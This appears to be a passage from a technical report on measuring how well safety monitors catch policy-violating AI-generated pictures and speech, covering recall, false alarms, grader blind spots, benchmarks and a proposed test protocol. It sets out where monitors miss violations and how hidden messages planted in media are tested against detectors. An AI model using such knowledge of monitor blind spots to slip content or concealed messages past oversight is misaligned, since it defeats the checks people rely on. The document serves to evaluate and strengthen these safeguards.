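12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9%

of the pictures, or about 20, and the actual number was 27. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56 and the actual number was 58. The layers therefore make largely separate mistakes, which is what a provider wants from a second layer. Without the prompt layer, the misses in standard mode would have risen from 27 to 87.

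### Why recall fell but safety did not

Thinking mode had much lower recall, yet about 99% of outputs were safe in both modes. The share of unsafe pictures that would reach a user is

u = v · (1 − r)

where v is the share of generated pictures that are violative and r is the recall of the two layers together. In standard mode, u is 22.0% × 3.9%, or 0.87%. In thinking mode, it is 6.7% × 12.5%, or 0.84%. The monitor did worse in thinking mode, but it had fewer violative pictures to catch, because OpenAI had trained that mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures.

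Recall (r) describes the monitor, while u describes the monitor and the generator together. A provider needs u to judge whether a product is safe, but someone who plans to use the monitor with a different generator needs r. If a generator produced violative pictures as often as standard mode did, and the monitor caught only 87.5% of them, about 2.8% of all pictures would be unsafe and reach users, more than three times as many.

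Thinking mode may have prevented the blatant violations and left the hard-to-catch ones. The table shows the thinking-mode counts scaled down to 3,112 pictures to test this.

| Violative pictures caught by | Standard mode | Thinking mode, scaled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers | 469 | 78 | −83% |
| Image layer only | 129 | 82 | −36% |
| Prompt layer only | 60 | 22 | −63% |
| Neither layer | 27 | 26 | −4% |
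| Total | 685 | 208 | −70% |

The number of pictures that both layers would have caught fell almost to zero, while the number that neither would have caught hardly changed. Because there were so few misses, the true change in the "neither" row could be anywhere from a 39% fall to a 52% rise. But even a 39% fall would be much smaller than the 72% fall in pictures that at least one layer would have caught, so the violations that remained in thinking mode were clearly harder for this monitor to catch.

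It is less clear why the prompt layer's recall fell from 77% to 48%. The prompts appear to have been the same in both modes. If the layer reads only what the user typed, it must classify each prompt the same way in both modes, and its recall could fall only because a different mix of prompts produced the violative pictures. But thinking mode can expand a basic prompt before drawing, and the layer may read the expanded version.

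The other possibility is that thinking mode draws the same violation more subtly. OpenAI could check this by taking the prompts that still produced violative pictures in thinking mode and looking at what standard mode drew for them. If the image layer also missed about 23% of the violative pictures that standard mode drew from these prompts, the prompts themselves were difficult. If it missed only about 13%, its rate for standard mode as a whole, thinking mode had made the pictures harder to judge.

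### How certain the recall figures are

A few hundred violative pictures can't fix a miss rate precisely. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for a rate p measured on n pictures:

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In standard mode, the range for the share of violative pictures missed is 2.7% to 5.7%. In thinking mode, it is 9.8% to 15.8%.

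The second range is too narrow. The first run in thinking mode produced so few violative pictures that OpenAI ran the same prompts again, making about 2.2 pictures per prompt. Two pictures from one prompt tend to resemble each other, so if the monitor misses one, it will probably miss the other. A common correction replaces n with

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of pictures per prompt and ρ is how strongly the results for one prompt agree, from 0 to 1. OpenAI doesn't publish ρ. If it were 0.5, and the violative pictures also came in groups of 2.2, then 464 pictures would provide only as much information as 290 independent ones. The range would widen to between 9.2% and 16.8%. That is still well above the range for standard mode, so the difference in recall is probably real.

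These ranges cover only sampling error. They don't account for mistakes by the grader or for kinds of request that OpenAI didn't think to include.

### False alarms at realistic base rates

The main test of Images 2.0 has no false-positive rate. The grader judged 2,427 of the standard-mode pictures acceptable, and OpenAI could have calculated a rate by counting how many of those the layers would have blocked. This rate would probably be higher than the rate for ordinary pictures, because all the prompts were attempts to cause violations, but it would be a useful upper estimate.

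The missing figure matters a great deal when violations are rare. Suppose recall is 96.1%, the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable pictures, and one picture in 10,000 is a violation. The last two numbers are assumptions. Among 10 million pictures, the results would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violative | 961 | 39 |
| Acceptable | 49,995 | 9,949,005 |

Only 1.9% of the flags would be correct. That might be tolerable if a flag sends the picture to a slower check, but not if it suspends the user's account. For at least half of the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,400 acceptable pictures, a false-positive rate of about 0.01%.

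Showing that a monitor's false-positive rate is no higher than about 0.01% takes a large test. If the monitor raises no false alarms on n acceptable pictures, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is about 3/n. A developer would therefore need to test about 31,000 acceptable pictures without a single false alarm.

Recall is even harder to measure in real use, because nobody knows which violations the monitor missed. In the example, only one unflagged picture in about 255,000 is a violation, so reviewers choosing at random would have to look at more than 25 million pictures to find 100 misses. They could find misses faster by mostly reviewing pictures that scored just below the monitor's threshold. To estimate recall, they would then weight each reviewed picture by the number of pictures it represents. They would still need some random checks, because the most serious failures may be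 violations that the monitor scored close to zero.

### Measuring precision on live uploads

Precision is easier to measure in real use because reviewers only need to look at flagged pictures. In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card, a document describing a model's intended uses and performance, for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The card covers offline and online evaluation separately.

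OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive, would therefore be about 1.9 times as high (1 / 0.52).

This kind of comparison is useful because it doesn't require knowing the base rate, which is the same for both tools. However, it doesn't show how precise either tool is. The ratio would be the same if precision rose from 1% to 1.9% or from 40% to 77%. It also doesn't show recall, since the two tools could find the same number of abusive images and miss many others.

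Three companies ran early tests of the classifier and reported different measures. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, which is precision at a strict threshold on one company's traffic. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which is not a measure of precision because a company may need more than one correct flag to ban someone. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is recall for one type of material. None of these figures can be used to predict the classifier's precision on another service.

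A classifier's overall recall can also hide large differences between groups. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the classifier's main signal detected 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. It missed images in the first group about 2.5 to 4 times as often. If the first group made up a tenth of a test set and recall on the rest was 88%, overall recall would still be about 85%.

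Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the difference and expect it to investigate the cause. They note that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their makers don't publish model cards. They also praise the detail on the trade-off between precision and recall, which helps other organisations choose a threshold and decide when a person should review a flag.

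Testing a monitor that detects child sexual abuse material requires special arrangements because possessing the images is a crime in most places. OpenAI trained and evaluated a classifier on access-controlled data from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit that runs a reporting hub for such material. Results on uploaded images may not carry over to images a generator produces. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* recommends that developers report performance on photographs and AI-generated images separately.

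### Checking the grader

A recall figure also depends on who decides which images count as violations. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, shows how much automated graders can differ. Two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. The study then compared three image classifiers with these labels.

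| Classifier | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 59.0% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 73.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 89.2% |

The study used OpenAI's model as its main grader and repeated part of the work with Unsafe Diffusion. With both graders, models that combine language and image generation produced more unsafe pictures than diffusion models did. But the choice of grader affected the results for individual models. On one set of prompts, the model Janus had a higher unsafe score than the model Bagel with OpenAI's grader (at least 0.54 versus 0.47) but a lower one with Unsafe Diffusion (0.39 versus 0.62).

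Good agreement on one set of pictures doesn't guarantee it on another. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested the same OpenAI moderation model, it missed about 70% of sexual pictures at their threshold. Simple agreement is also a flattering measure when most pictures belong to one class. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The two people who labelled the 400 images had a kappa of 0.79. In a separate labelling task on gender, they agreed on 95.6% of pictures but had a kappa of 0.78, because chance alone would have produced agreement about 80% of the time.

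OpenAI's ten judgements per picture reduce random mistakes by the grader, but they also make it more consistently wrong about pictures it misunderstands. Suppose each judgement of a particular picture is independent and has an 80% chance of being right. At least six of the ten will then be right 97% of the time. If the grader misunderstands the picture, so that each judgement has only a 20% chance of being right, at least six will be right less than 1% of the time.

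The meaning of "consensus" matters too, and OpenAI doesn't define it. If all ten judgements had to agree, the violative set would exclude borderline pictures, and measured recall would be higher than under a simple majority.

A grader that shares the monitor's blind spots causes a more serious problem. Let g be the share of violative pictures that the grader recognises, r₁ the monitor's recall on those pictures, and r₀ its recall on the violative pictures that the grader missed. The monitor's true recall is

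r = g · r₁ + (1 − g) · r₀

but the evaluation measures only r₁. Suppose the grader overlooks 10% of violations because it can't follow procedures drawn with arrows. If the monitor is good at reading arrows and r₀ equals r₁, the measured recall is still correct. If the monitor can't follow arrows either and r₀ is zero, a measured recall of 96.1% corresponds to a true recall of 86.5%. The published results would look the same in both cases.

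The grader can also wrongly condemn acceptable pictures, which makes the monitor look worse than it is. If the grader did this to just 1% of the acceptable standard-mode pictures, and the monitor correctly passed them, they would account for about 24 of the 27 apparent misses. OpenAI could check this with little effort by having people look at all 85 pictures that both layers missed across the two modes. To find violations that the grader and the monitor both miss, people would also have to review a sample of the pictures that both passed.

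A grader can have an advantage over the monitor if it is told what to look for. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,432 prompts in 14 categories of risk. For each prompt, people examined the resulting pictures and recorded which visible elements made them risky. The grader receives a description of those elements and checks new pictures for them. With this help, a model with only 3 billion parameters was right 91.8% of the time, well ahead of existing detectors. But a grader looking for a particular weapon may miss something else that the generator added.

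### Comparing pictures with text

Developers also need to know whether a system is less safe when it produces pictures than when it produces text. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, March 2026) tested 15 models, most of which both take in and produce text and pictures. Its 6,802 test cases cover seven combinations of input and output, four ending in a picture and three in text. The table shows how often three of the models produced harmful output.

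| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Nexus-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture from text | 26.4% | 44.0% | 42.6% |
| Picture editing | 29.0% | 51.6% | 40.2% |
| Combining pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% | 28.2% |
| Editing over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% | 19.4% |
| Text from text | 6.2% | 36.4% | 43.1% |
| Text from a picture | 5.5% | 26.5% | 42.5% |
| Multimodal understanding | 12.7% | 36.0% | 41.9% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that tasks with picture output are consistently more vulnerable than tasks with text output. The two commercial models fit this conclusion well. GPT-5, for example, had an average harmful output rate of 30% for pictures and 8% for text. Some open models don't fit it, including Nexus-GEN, which produced harmful text more often than harmful pictures on most tasks. One likely reason is that a weak model can look safe because it fails to draw what the user asked for, particularly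 after several rounds of editing. Lee and colleagues recognise this problem and add a separate score that compares a judge's view of each output with the model's own.

The comparison between media has another limitation. Lee and colleagues turned each description of a harmful result into several tasks, so that the intended harm stays the same while the inputs vary. But they used 781 descriptions for the four picture tasks and a separate 1,226, with different categories of harm, for the three text tasks. A model's results for editing pictures and for combining them are therefore directly comparable. Any difference between its picture and text results may be partly due to the different descriptions.

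UniSAFE used three AI models as judges, and their average scores had a 0.96 correlation with those of human raters. But each judge came from the same family as one of the tested models, so a shared blind spot could affect some models' results more than others. UniSAFE also doesn't cover speech, and it tests whole systems, including any refusals, so its rates don't measure a monitor's performance separately.

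### A protocol for pictures and speech

An evaluation should start with a written threat model that states who might misuse the system, how many attempts they can make and what counts as success. Suppose a monitor catches half of all pictures that violate policy. Someone who wants one gory picture succeeds on half of their attempts, while someone who needs a ten-page visual guide gets every page on the first try only once in 1,024 times. If the system allows unlimited attempts, the second person needs only about 20 on average. Anthropic's definition of a serious weakness came close to this standard because it required answers to several questions, whereas the main Images 2.0 test counts pictures one at a time.

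To compare media fairly, a developer should present the same content as text, as a picture and as speech. The picture versions should include a page of writing and a diagram with few words, since OCR helps much more with the page. Someone must check that every version conveys the same thing, or the generator's mistakes, such as garbled labels, will affect the monitor's score. If a guard takes its policy as an input, the content doesn't have to be dangerous. The developer could write a policy that forbids instructions for assembling one particular bookcase and test whether the guard recognises them in each form. This wouldn't test the guard's knowledge of hazardous subjects.

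Using the same items in each medium also measures the difference between media more precisely. Suppose a monitor catches 180 of 200 items as text and 150 as pictures, a difference of 15 percentage points. If it catches 35 items only as text and 5 only as pictures, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 5.8 points, compared with about 7.3 for separate sets of 200 items. Ivry and Watanabe used matched content to compare spoken conversations with their transcripts, and UniSAFE uses it among its picture tasks. Tests on speech also need cases where the voice itself makes the words harmful, such as those in AudioSafetyBench.

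The acceptable items in the test set should include difficult ones, such as school laboratory posters, medical photographs and actors shouting in a play. These test whether the monitor applies the policy correctly in hard cases. Developers should report false positives on them separately from false positives on ordinary traffic, which indicate how many people the monitor will inconvenience. OpenAI did part of this for Sora 2 by reporting a false-positive rate for each category.

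Results should be broken down by category and language because averages hide weak spots. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of generators, the PixArt model produced risky pictures for 77% of prompts on average but for only 21% of those requesting explicit pornography, apparently because its developers had concentrated on that category. None of the five filters they tested could recognise the whole range of risks. Detailed results require a larger test, however. If OpenAI had divided its 685 policy-violating pictures equally among eight categories, each would have had about 86. Three misses in one category would be consistent with a true miss rate anywhere between 1% and 10%. The CSAM card shows why developers should also report results by the characteristics of the people depicted.

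A fixed set of prompts becomes less informative once developers have used it to improve the monitor. An evaluation therefore needs testers, human or automated, who change their approach after seeing what the system blocks. Developers should report how much effort the testers spent and what they found, as Anthropic did with its counts of queries and serious weaknesses. A final round should use new testers, because the earlier testers' findings may already have shaped the monitor. The main Images 2.0 test used challenging prompts, but its description doesn't mention testers who adapted to the monitor's responses.

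Developers should report a monitor's delay and computation in the same table as its recall, because they can often improve one by worsening another. For a still picture, they should report the time and computation that each check adds. For live speech or video, they should also report the exposure window, including its longest values, since an average can hide the one call in a hundred where the monitor reacted far too late. Cao and colleagues' video test reports harmful frames, checking effort and interruptions together. The Images 2.0 card reports neither delay nor computation.

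The developer should test separately for hidden messages by planting messages of several sizes in generated pictures and recordings. Some of the hiding methods should be absent from the detector's training data, as in Sun and colleagues' tests, and the test set should include clean items from the same generator. The developer should report recall at a fixed false-positive rate and how much hidden information remains after sanitisation. For agents that exchange media, the developer can also measure Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap between the receiver and an outsider, though this measure still needs to be tested on pictures and sound.

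Developers should repeat the evaluation whenever the generator changes, even if the monitor stays the same. Zhang and colleagues found that more capable generators tended to produce risky pictures more often, partly because they follow complicated requests better. With Images 2.0, a new mode alone lowered the two layers' combined recall by almost nine percentage points.
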